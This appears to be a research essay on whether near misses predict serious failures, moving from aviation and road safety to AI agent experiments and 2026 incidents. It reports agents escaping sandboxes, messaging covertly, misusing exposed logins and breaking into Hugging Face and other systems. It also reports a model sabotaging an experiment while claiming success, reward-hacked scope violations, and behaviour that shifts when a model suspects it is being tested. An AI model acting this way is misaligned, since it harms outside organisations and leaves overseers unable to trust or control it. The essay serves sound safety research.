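Reporting can be nearly complete for some kinds of events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A bird strike often leaves remains or a dent, but two aircraft that pass too close leave no such evidence, and pilots have to judge whether there was a danger. Michigan Public (2025) describes a national FAA database of more than 8,700 reports of these close passes, generally between aircraft less than 500 feet apart.

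### Close approaches near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, then examined years of data on how close helicopters and airplanes had come to each other there.

KBIA (2025), a public radio station, reports the most widely quoted figures. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport had 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 close approaches between commercial airplanes and helicopters. In 85 of these, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

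NTSB chair Homendy (2026) compares several other measures in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. The table converts the figures to yearly rates.

| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | About 18 a year |
| Position data, wide limits | Approaches within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | About 4,700 a year |
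| Position data, narrow limits | Approaches within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | About 26 a year |
| Radar data for two helicopter routes | Approaches within 500 feet | About 67 a year |
| FAA reviews of 874 automatic reports | Events that reviewers classed as near collisions | 0 in three years |

Comparing the 18 reports with the 26 very close approaches is fairer than comparing them with all 4,700 approaches. Most of the 4,700 were probably routine, because helicopter crews at this airport often took responsibility for keeping clear of airplanes by sight. But the 18 reports may describe largely different events from the 26, so dividing 18 by 26 doesn't give the share of very close approaches that pilots reported.

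The zero is harder to excuse because the FAA had designed its automatic system to pick out potentially dangerous events using objective criteria, but its reviewers then read the reports subjectively and looked mainly for breaches of the rules. Two aircraft can pass close to each other even when both crews follow the rules, which may be a sign that the rules are inadequate.

### A warning or only hindsight

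The close approaches were a warning about where a collision might happen. In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. A group of controllers from the airport's tower then proposed moving or closing that part of the helicopter route, and made more proposals in later years. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used such markings only for hazards on the ground.

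The problem was visible in the route's geometry, without data on thousands of events. A helicopter flying over the riverbank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal approach to one of the runways. The gap was even smaller if the helicopter strayed towards the middle of the river. In Wei and Heim's terms, the route was a dangerous situation whether or not any aircraft came close on a given day.

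How likely a collision was is a much harder question. Here is a crude estimate from the 85 very close approaches. Assume that all horizontal and vertical distances within the narrow limits were equally likely. An airliner and a helicopter of these sizes collide if they pass within about 65 feet of each other horizontally and 20 feet vertically. The chance per approach is then

$$\frac{65}{1{,}500} \times \frac{20}{200} \approx 0.0043,$$

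and 85 approaches give an expected 0.37 collisions in 39 months, or about one every nine years.

That estimate would have been alarming, but it ignores that pilots swerve when they see another aircraft, which makes the smallest distances rarer than the others. If last-moment avoidance works 99 times out of 100, the estimate falls to one collision in about 900 years. The position data aren't enough to determine which figure is closer, because that depends on how often last-moment avoidance fails.

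Several barriers failed together that night. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but a 0.8-second press of a microphone key in the helicopter blocked most of the instruction. The airliner's collision-avoidance system warned its crew of traffic, but by design it gives no steering commands to a descending airplane below 900 feet. The helicopter crew said they could see the airliner, but they were probably not looking at it. A risk estimate that assumed these barriers fail independently would have been far too low.

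A single collision also can't show whether the rate of close approaches predicts collisions. To test that, researchers would need the same counts from airports where no collision occurred. If 20 other airports had as many close approaches per flight, no one could have used the figure of 15,214 to single out Washington. Such comparisons are difficult because the FAA had no standard measure of "too close". Its national review of helicopter routes after the accident also left out the Washington airport.

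The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to evaluate the available data in the probable cause. It recommends that the FAA adopt an objective definition of close encounters and publish a database of them. These steps would eventually make it possible to compare airports, but midair collisions are so rare that a clear result might take decades.

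### Checking estimates at road junctions

Crashes at road junctions are common enough to allow a more direct check. Songchitruksa and Tarko applied their extreme-value method to right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. At seven of them, the estimated number of crashes fell within the confidence interval around the recorded number.

This is encouraging but not very strong evidence. If a junction has had four crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 10, so estimates of 2 and 9 would both pass. An accurate method should have passed at nearly all of the junctions. Songchitruksa and Tarko blamed short observation periods for much of the error. They also compared their estimates with past crashes, so the test doesn't show how well the method forecasts.

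### How people respond to near misses

Near misses can also change the risk they are used to estimate, because people react to them. In experiments published in 2008, Dillon and Tinsley found that people judged a manager whose project escaped failure by luck much as they judged one whose project simply succeeded. People who knew about earlier near misses also made riskier choices than people who didn't, apparently because the good outcomes made the danger seem smaller.

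How a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. In 2012 Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A log entry that records only "delete command blocked" encourages complacency. Adding that the backup had failed its last test would help readers see that a disaster almost happened.

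Homendy describes something similar in the Washington control tower. Letting pilots keep themselves apart by sight had worked so often that controllers came to expect it to work. Collision warnings were also common, and could be heard during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the accident. Researchers estimate that 81–87% of such alerts at other US facilities are a nuisance, so controllers may learn to respond slowly to the real ones.

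*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. It found that an airline's safety improved after its own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of serious danger.

People also can't learn from near misses they don't know about. Helicopters near Washington regularly triggered collision alarms in airliners, but most of the helicopter operators didn't know they were involved. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

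Near misses look like worse predictors than they are when people learn from them. If engineers fully fixed the cause of every near miss, no near miss would precede an accident of the same kind. A statistical test would then show that near misses don't predict accidents, even though each one was a real warning. If near misses instead made people complacent, they would help cause accidents and so predict them better. The people who decide what access to give an AI agent can become complacent in this way, although a model with fixed weights doesn't between separate runs.

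### When near misses predict harm

These records differ in four ways that affect prediction: whether near misses could have led to harm by the same route as serious accidents, whether the system stays the same, what share of the events people detect, and whether the exposure is known.

| Record | Same route to harm | Stable system | Detection | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US mines | Mostly not | Varies by mine | Legal duty, but probably incomplete | Hours worked | Weak prediction |
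| Construction in US states | Partly | Unclear | Differs between states | Number of workers | No useful prediction, perhaps reversed |
| Position data near Washington | Yes | No | Nearly complete | Number of flights | Showed where the danger was; rate untested |
| Road junctions | Yes | Over short periods | Cameras record every vehicle | Hours observed | Matched past crashes at 7 of 12 |

Small changes to a system can matter, and they are easy to overlook. At the Washington airport, traffic was growing and the mix of aircraft was changing. In 2023, the tower also stopped requiring supervisors to record when and why they gave one controller responsibility for both helicopters and airplanes. Homendy thinks this made supervisors less likely to consider the risk. One controller was doing both jobs on the night of the collision. A collision rate estimated from the years before 2023 would have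 described a somewhat different system from the one operating that night.

AI developers can detect near misses and measure exposure better than most of these industries, at least in their own tests, because they can log every tool call. But their systems will usually be less stable, since a new model or tool can suddenly change how an agent behaves. To check whether near misses and harm arise in the same way, developers can compare the two by type, as Moore and colleagues did. If 73% of an agent's near misses are blocked delete commands but most of its harm comes from messages it sends to outsiders, the developer should estimate the two risks separately, because a fall in blocked deletions wouldn't show that the agent can be trusted with email.

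## Experiments that count near misses and failures in the same agents

Tests of AI agents avoid some of the problems with industrial records, because researchers can give every agent the same tasks and tools. A few experiments have counted both milder events and serious failures this way, though their figures come from tests and training rather than customer use.

### Limits that get lost between agents

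*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that work in teams. In each of 600 simulated office tasks, the user asks for some work and sets a limit on it. For example, the user might ask the agents to prepare a batch of payments but pay nobody until the user approves. The agents have the tools to make the payments, and the task contains nothing meant to trick them.

The researchers organised the agents in nine ways. One was a single agent working alone. In four others, the agents formed a network of equals that passed work to each other. In the remaining four, supervisors divided up the work and passed it down through one to three levels. The study counted two kinds of event:

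- Lost limit: the user's limit was weakened or missing in what an agent received from a colleague before acting. A language model judged this from the log.
- Unauthorised action: an agent did something the user had reserved for later approval. Fixed rules checked this.

A near miss is a run in which a limit is lost but no agent takes an unauthorised action. In one failed run, a user wanted a child's immunisation record prepared for a school but not sent until a nurse had reviewed it. The lead agent passed this on correctly, but one of the two supervisors below it forwarded an empty message, and both of that supervisor's workers sent the record. The other half of the team received the limit and stopped at a draft. If the two workers who sent the record had also stopped at a draft, the run would have been a near miss.

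The table averages the four networks and the four hierarchies for each model.

| Model | Networks: lost limit | Networks: unauthorised action | Hierarchies: lost limit | Hierarchies: unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9% | 1.8% | 9.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 1.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
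| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.9% | 0.3% | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol as lead, Nano for the rest | 43.2% | 0.2% | 50.9% | 24.9% |

Across the 40 combinations of a single model and a team structure, the correlation between lost limits and unauthorised actions was −0.26. Taken at face value, this means teams that lost more limits were slightly less likely to overstep them.

That result depends almost entirely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which, in every structure, had near misses in at least 33.5% of runs but unauthorised actions in no more than 1.5%. Without Sol, the correlation is +0.38. Within individual models, which have only eight structures each, it ranges from +0.98 for GPT-5.4 Nano to −0.54 for Sol. The data are also inconsistent, because the published rates imply about 55 lost limits for Qwen3.7 Plus, but a breakdown of where the losses happened lists 733.

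Most failures didn't involve a lost limit, which is a bigger problem for using these near misses as a warning. In the hierarchies of the first four models, at least three quarters of the runs with an unauthorised action had no recorded lost limit. The judge caught 83% of lost limits in a check against human labels, so the ones it missed probably explain only a small part of this. In most of these failures, the agents apparently still had the user's limit and overstepped it.

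Sol's lost limits were still a hazard. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead and used the cheaper Nano for all the other agents, hierarchies lost the limit about as often as before, but unauthorised actions rose from 1.0% to 24.9% of runs. All-Nano teams had a rate of 9.4%. Sol's near misses were therefore little help in estimating the risk from all-Sol teams, but they were a warning of what could happen if someone replaced the careful Sol workers. The lost limits may not explain the whole increase, since Sol may also divide up work differently from Nano.

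### Near misses and failures compete

Because a run can't be both a near miss and a failure, anything that turns one into the other makes the two counts move in opposite directions. Let $L$ be the share of runs with a lost limit and $c$ the probability that an agent then oversteps it. Ignoring failures that happen in other ways,

$$\text{near misses} = L(1-c), \qquad \text{failures} = Lc.$$

If $L$ rises and $c$ stays the same, both counts rise. If $c$ rises and $L$ stays the same, near misses fall as failures rise. Here are invented figures for two agents, per 1,000 runs:

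| | Lost limits | Share overstepped | Near misses | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, January | 100 | 10% | 90 | 10 |
| Agent A, February | 200 | 10% | 180 | 20 |
| Agent A, March | 200 | 60% | 80 | 120 |
| Agent B, January | 50 | 80% | 10 | 40 |
| Agent B, February | 100 | 80% | 20 | 80 |

From January to February, near misses and failures double for both agents, which makes near misses a good guide to failures within each agent. But agent A has more near misses and fewer failures than agent B, so the correlation across the four rows for those months is −0.65. In March, agent A becomes less careful after losing a limit. Its near misses fall by more than half while its failures rise sixfold, so a manager who looked only at near misses would think things had improved.

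The −0.26 compares unauthorised actions with all lost limits, and both can occur in the same run, so this competition didn't produce it. But it shares the example's other weakness. It compares different teams at one time, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a rise in one agent's near misses means that more failures are coming. Testing that would require counting near misses in one batch of runs, counting failures in a later batch from the same agent, and checking whether the near misses improve on a forecast made from past failures alone. Xu and colleagues ran each task only once per combination, so this test isn't possible with their data.

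*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) provides a real example of competing outcomes. Wu and Gong gave five models 60 risky requests each, with the information needed to spot the problem hidden from the agent. In one, a user asked the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, and an unmarked file in the folder was restricted to HR staff. Human reviewers recorded whether the agent violated the policy or avoided violating it, for example by declining or hedging.

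| Instructions | Violated | Avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No policy rules | 286 | 14 |
| General policy rules added | 122 | 178 |

If every avoided violation counts as a near miss, adding the rules made near misses almost 13 times as common while cutting violations by 57%. The two counts always add up to 300, so one rises whenever the other falls. Many of the 178 violations avoided with the rules may have been reliable refusals, which don't count as near misses under the probability-based definition. Wu and Gong ran each case only once per model and set of instructions, so their results can't distinguish reliable agents from lucky ones.

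The same thing can happen when researchers sort runs by the worst thing the agent did. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) placed models in a fictional AI lab where the agent had objected to an experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 openly interfered with the experiment in 13 of 20 runs and never did so secretly. Gemini 3.1 Pro openly interfered in 8 runs and secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11. In one of those 11, it replaced a data file with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. Gemini would look like the safer model if only open interference were counted.

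### Counting attempts with completed actions

The simplest way to stop near misses and failures from competing is to add them together. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) measured attempted and completed violations in a simulated bank, using two older open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The rules banned transfers of more than $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. One version of the bank's software blocked forbidden transfers, and the other let them through.

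On tasks that required some arithmetic first, Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed one in 41% of cases in the permissive version. These figures come from separate runs, so they don't show that half of its attempts failed. The agent may also have behaved differently in the two versions. In the paper's example, Llama or Mistral (the paper doesn't specify which) tried to send $2,000 at once when the software blocked such transfers, but sent two payments of $1,000 when the software allowed them. The researchers had turned off random sampling and meant the agent to see the same information in both versions, so its first move should have been the same.

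Still, the choice of count matters a great deal here. With perfect blocking, Llama scores zero on completed violations and 82% on attempts. But in Xu and colleagues' unprotected teams, including attempts barely changes the result because nothing blocked them. DeepSeek's three-level teams made 104.2 attempts at reserved actions per 100 runs and completed 103.8.

Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the bank's rules. With tools, it attempted or completed violations in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the kind of task. A developer who tested only the model's advice would have had no warning of these violations.

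### Anthropic's replications

Anthropic tested eight models in its simulations of the 2026 incidents. In one scenario, the model does a hacking exercise that it can't solve without leaving the permitted scope. Severely harmful actions include breaking into a third party's system and planting a malicious software package. In another scenario, the model does ordinary technical work, such as software or data engineering, that it can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

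| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox | Involved in the four real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Early version |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | No |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | No |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | No |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | No |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | No |

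Mythos 5 did worst in the hacking exercise, which is consistent with the fact that it caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. But this doesn't count as a successful prediction, because Anthropic designed the exercise to reproduce behaviour it had already seen. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not shown misalignment this severe. None of them had combined a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution.

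Even in hindsight, the exercise results match the incidents only for Mythos 5. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, yet it had a lower rate in the exercise than Opus 4.8, which wasn't involved in any of the four incidents. Chance may partly explain this, since a model could only cause an incident if it was working in a misconfigured environment.

Across these eight models, the correlation between attempts to leave a sandbox and severely harmful actions is only about 0.2, although such attempts are a plausible warning sign of worse behaviour. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.8. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the technical tasks but took severely harmful actions in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

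Milder misbehaviour in training did not consistently predict severe misbehaviour either. Anthropic measured how often models recognised a rule and then argued their way around it. Late in training, this happened in 2.6% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 2.5% for Mythos 5.1. In simulated scenarios designed to provoke severe forms of the same reasoning, Opus 4.6 was among the worst models and Mythos 5.1 among the best. The models trained on different mixes of tasks, which makes their training rates hard to compare.

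An experiment that changed the milder behaviour directly gives better evidence of a link. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face. The variant attacked the simulated site in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did so in any run. This suggests that a tendency to cheat can develop into much worse behaviour. The experiment doesn't measure how much the risk grows when an ordinary model's reward-hacking rate rises by one percentage point.

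### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

All the comparisons so far use one kind of event as a guide to another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict rare failures of a single kind from how close a model came to them in a small test. Suppose a model gives a harmless reply to a dangerous question but would give a harmful one in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. A normal test records a pass, whereas Jones and colleagues record the 1 in 1,000, which is the probability of harm $p$ with the branch point at the start.

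Their method works like this:

1. Measure $p$ for every question in the test, either by sampling many replies or from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a harmful reply.
2. Take the ten questions with the highest values.
3. Fit a curve relating how high $p$ is to how rare a question that dangerous is.
4. Extend the curve to the number of questions that users will ask.

The curve comes from extreme value theory, like the estimates for road junctions. If $Q(n)$ is the value of $p$ that only one question in $n$ reaches, the method assumes that for large $n$

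$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where the test determines $C$ and $k$. For example, suppose that one question in 100 has a $p$ of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least 0.1%. The logarithm of $p$ then shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase in $n$, which gives these forecasts:

| One question in | Has a $p$ of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
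| 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 questions and saw no harmful replies could expect the worst of a million questions to produce a harmful reply about 5% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the highest $p$ among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

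That is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were typically wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more.

The results are encouraging for near-miss counting because they show that closeness to a failure can help predict failures of the same kind. But applying the method to agents would take a lot of computation. Most of the experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful reply, which a model can calculate in a single pass. An agent can cause the same harm through many sequences of actions, so measuring a $p$ of 0.1% on each of 1,000 tasks would take at least a million complete runs.

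### From tests to real use

The forecasts also assume that test questions and real ones come from the same distribution. Such a match is hard to achieve for agents, partly because a model may behave differently if its input looks like a test.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of test runs but 5% of real ones. If it causes harm in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and 2% when it doesn't, its rate of harm is about 0.3% in tests and 1.9% in real use. If suspicion instead makes harm more likely, with harm in 10% of runs when it suspects a test and 2% when it doesn't, the rate is 9.2% in tests and 2.4% in real use. Tests can therefore understate or overstate the rate of harm in real use.

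In 12 of its 20 runs in the fictional lab, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Twenty runs are too few to tell whether suspicion made sabotage much more likely, much less likely or neither. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so other models may have lower rates only because nobody searched as hard for a version of it that would make them misbehave.

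In Anthropic's hacking exercise, models seem to have behaved worse when they suspected the situation was fake. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it believed the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people were bots or actors. These beliefs were correct in the exercise, which is a reason not to apply the rates directly to real use. But the harmful runs are still relevant, because Mythos 5 said much the same about its environment when it attacked real systems.

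Researchers can calculate separate rates for runs with and without signs of suspicion, but this works only if models write their suspicions down. The UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If a model stopped mentioning its suspicions, it would seem to have fewer of them, even if nothing else about it had changed.

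A developer could use near misses to partly check whether the failure rate in tests applies to customer use. Serious failures are too rare in customer use to compare with test results, but the developer could count near misses of the same kind in tests and in a sample of customer runs, using the same model and detector. If near misses are ten times as common in tests, the test failure rate is probably a poor estimate for customer use. If the rates match, the developer has some reason to trust the test, though a model could still respond differently to a lost limit when it believes the consequences are real.

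## What happened before the serious failures of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later traced similar behaviour back to the spring, which makes this the best-documented case of a serious AI agent failure preceded by warnings.

Everything in the sequence happened in training or internal testing, where the agents lacked many of the safeguards in customers' versions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation when they run with the ChatGPT set-up. The sequence therefore can't show how often such events happen in customer use.

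### Nine weeks of warnings

The agents worked in separate sandboxes but shared an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI hadn't intended this service to let agents reach the internet or communicate with each other. The table follows OpenAI's technical report. Unless otherwise noted, the last column classifies each step relative to one harm event, "agents break into another organisation's systems".

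| Date | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed | No sign that anyone noticed | Near miss for unauthorised internet access |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving each other messages in the service | No sign that anyone noticed | Precursor |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and some forbidden internet access | Precursor |
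| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the service and probed the internal network | On-call staff followed up an alert and advised that the evaluation didn't have to stop | Precursor, and a harm event inside OpenAI |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out the service | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew about | Precursor, and a harm event inside OpenAI |
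| 7 July | Agents started work again | OpenAI resumed the evaluations | Dangerous situation |
| 8–9 July | Agents got back online, set up a new message board and broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider | No sign that anyone noticed | Harm event |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July | Harm event |

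Some steps have two labels because an event can harm one party and be a warning for another. The outage on 4 July damaged OpenAI's own system, but for outside companies it was only a precursor.

The attempt on 8 May is a borderline near miss. If it would have failed every time, it is better recorded as a failed attempt, but only reruns could show whether it would. Agents succeeded with the same general approach 18 days later, but by then they had notes from other agents to help them.

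The May entries might understate what had already happened. On 13 May, an agent with permission to browse the web used a Hugging Face user's login token, which was exposed online, to look for a file. On 26 May, agents on an unrelated project found six such tokens and used them to write to the site. If using a stranger's account counts as harm, the first harm event was on 13 May, about two months before the breach.

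Agents also caused a near miss on 9 July, when they replaced a trusted item in the shared service with their own version. Other OpenAI workloads could have picked it up and run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, apparently because none happened to request it at the right time.

### Why the later attempts succeeded

An agent usually starts a run without information from earlier failed runs, but these agents left notes for one another on the message board. The agent that started the board on 12 May couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a message asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own. The success on 26 May relied partly on information from the board, and a month later agents were sharing working methods there. Each attempt could therefore make the next one more likely to succeed, so a risk estimate that treated the runs as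 independent would have been too low.

The model and the tasks also changed. Most of the July attack came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent. It was working on ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation with 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

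Tasks that agents couldn't complete had also set off the events of 8 and 12 May. On 8 May, the agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive but had no internet access. Counting such tasks might have given a more useful warning than counting near misses, because a developer can look for impossible tasks before starting any agents.

The number of agents probably mattered too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

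An agent on the message board on 11 July therefore had a probability above 0.9 of joining a break-in. Yet agents had used an earlier board for more than seven weeks, from mid-May to early July, and OpenAI has reported no break-in at another organisation from that period. The probability that a message board leads to harm evidently depends a great deal on the model, the tasks and whether an attack is already under way.

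### What the responders knew

People at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem three times before the breach. The first time was in late May, when the internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't explain what the team did about it.

On 27 June the on-call staff traced the alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff apparently didn't know that agents had taken administrator control the day before, since responders didn't find the evidence until 5 July.

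The July responders knew about the administrator control, but the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or its significance, even though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. To fix what looked like a security flaw, the responders removed the agents' shared password, blocked the routes they had found and told the service's developer about the vulnerability. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild.

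A shared record might have helped more than another detector. If all three observations had been recorded in one file under the same cause, the July responders would have seen that agents had been getting around their limits for six weeks, in more than one way. They might then have asked why the agents kept trying, as well as how they had got in.

OpenAI accepts that it reacted too slowly. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post published the same day says they should have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

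OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had similar monitors in July, but they didn't cover these evaluations. Better coverage is worth having, but staff had already noticed related activity 46 and 14 days before the breach. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents.

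Most of this account comes from OpenAI's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues looked almost entirely at activity from 7 July onwards. Their scope excluded the May events and whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

### When a near miss earns a reward

Near misses in training can make an agent more dangerous. Suppose an agent goes outside its permitted scope to finish a broken task, harms nobody and gets the right answer. The operator may call this a near miss, but training rewards it as a success, which makes the behaviour more likely.

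OpenAI found cases like this when it reviewed the training of the models involved. One agent had to set a social media post's update time to a particular value, but the interface had no setting for it. The agent discovered that its browser had more privileges than intended, took control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. Another agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It accessed the original through a flaw in the test set-up, copied it and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the July model.

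If training rewards an agent for going out of bounds, a risk estimate could quickly become obsolete. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent at first goes out of bounds in 1 of every 1,000 attempts at a broken task. Only those attempts earn a reward, so each round of training raises the odds of going out of bounds by 10%. The agent will go out of bounds in about 1 attempt in 100 after 24 rounds, and in about half of all attempts after 72. An estimate from the first round would then be too low by a factor of about 500.

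OpenAI says only that reinforcement may have contributed to the rise in probing. The model could also have become better at finding such routes as its general ability improved. Anthropic looked for a similar trend in its own training and found that biased reasoning occurred but didn't become more common.

In the same OpenAI training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, while the rate of serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply. A simple count of near misses could have hidden this rise, but weighting each message by its chance of leading to harm would probably have revealed it.

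Rebuilding the shared service wiped the agents' notes, but it couldn't remove anything that training had reinforced in the model. OpenAI notes that the agents that set up the new board in July came from a model it had trained while the first board and the internet route were open. A capable model might have come up with the idea anyway, but a developer who finds a rewarded near miss should still fix the environment and then test whether the model now tries the same thing elsewhere.

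### Anthropic's milder cases

Anthropic's incidents also had forerunners, but these were much less specific. The company attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Anthropic's system cards had already described milder forms of both. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing, which it had earlier called unethical. Claude Mythos Preview recklessly searched a system for user credentials.

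Anthropic considers the break-ins more severe cases of the same failings, not a new kind of misalignment. The system cards were therefore a reasonable guide to the kinds of failure that might occur, but neither they nor the pre-release tests gave much idea of how severe those failures could be. Nobody could have used the price-fixing to estimate the chance that a different model would upload a malicious package to a public repository.

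A forecast based on the trend across models would also have been too optimistic about Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying incident. Anthropic found that biased reasoning generally declined over time across its production models, but Mythos 5 did unusually badly.

Anthropic's logs contained a much better warning. The break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) dates the earliest of the other three incidents to April. All four occurred in misconfigured evaluations from the same outside partner. If Anthropic had found the January case within a few weeks, it could have checked the partner's other evaluations before April. It couldn't rely on the victims to warn it, because the two organisations it managed to reach about the later incidents hadn't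 noticed anything.

The misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour, though. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic notes that the model was deliberately given internet access in that case.

METR doesn't seem to have published the findings of its own investigation yet. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate, lighter review for METR, based only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August.

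### How strong the evidence is

The best reason to think that OpenAI's near misses predicted the breach is that they followed much the same path. In both May and July, agents that couldn't complete their tasks used the same shared service to reach the internet and exchange messages. In both months, agents also used exposed logins to get into Hugging Face accounts. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity on Hugging Face was connected to the July breach. If it wasn't, agents on unrelated projects went to Hugging Face independently, which suggests a general tendency rather than one unlucky chain of events. However, Hugging Face is an obvious place to look for datasets, so the coincidence is less striking than it may seem.

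The incidents also became more severe over the two months. The first was a failed attempt, followed by unauthorised internet access, then control of an OpenAI service, and finally break-ins elsewhere.

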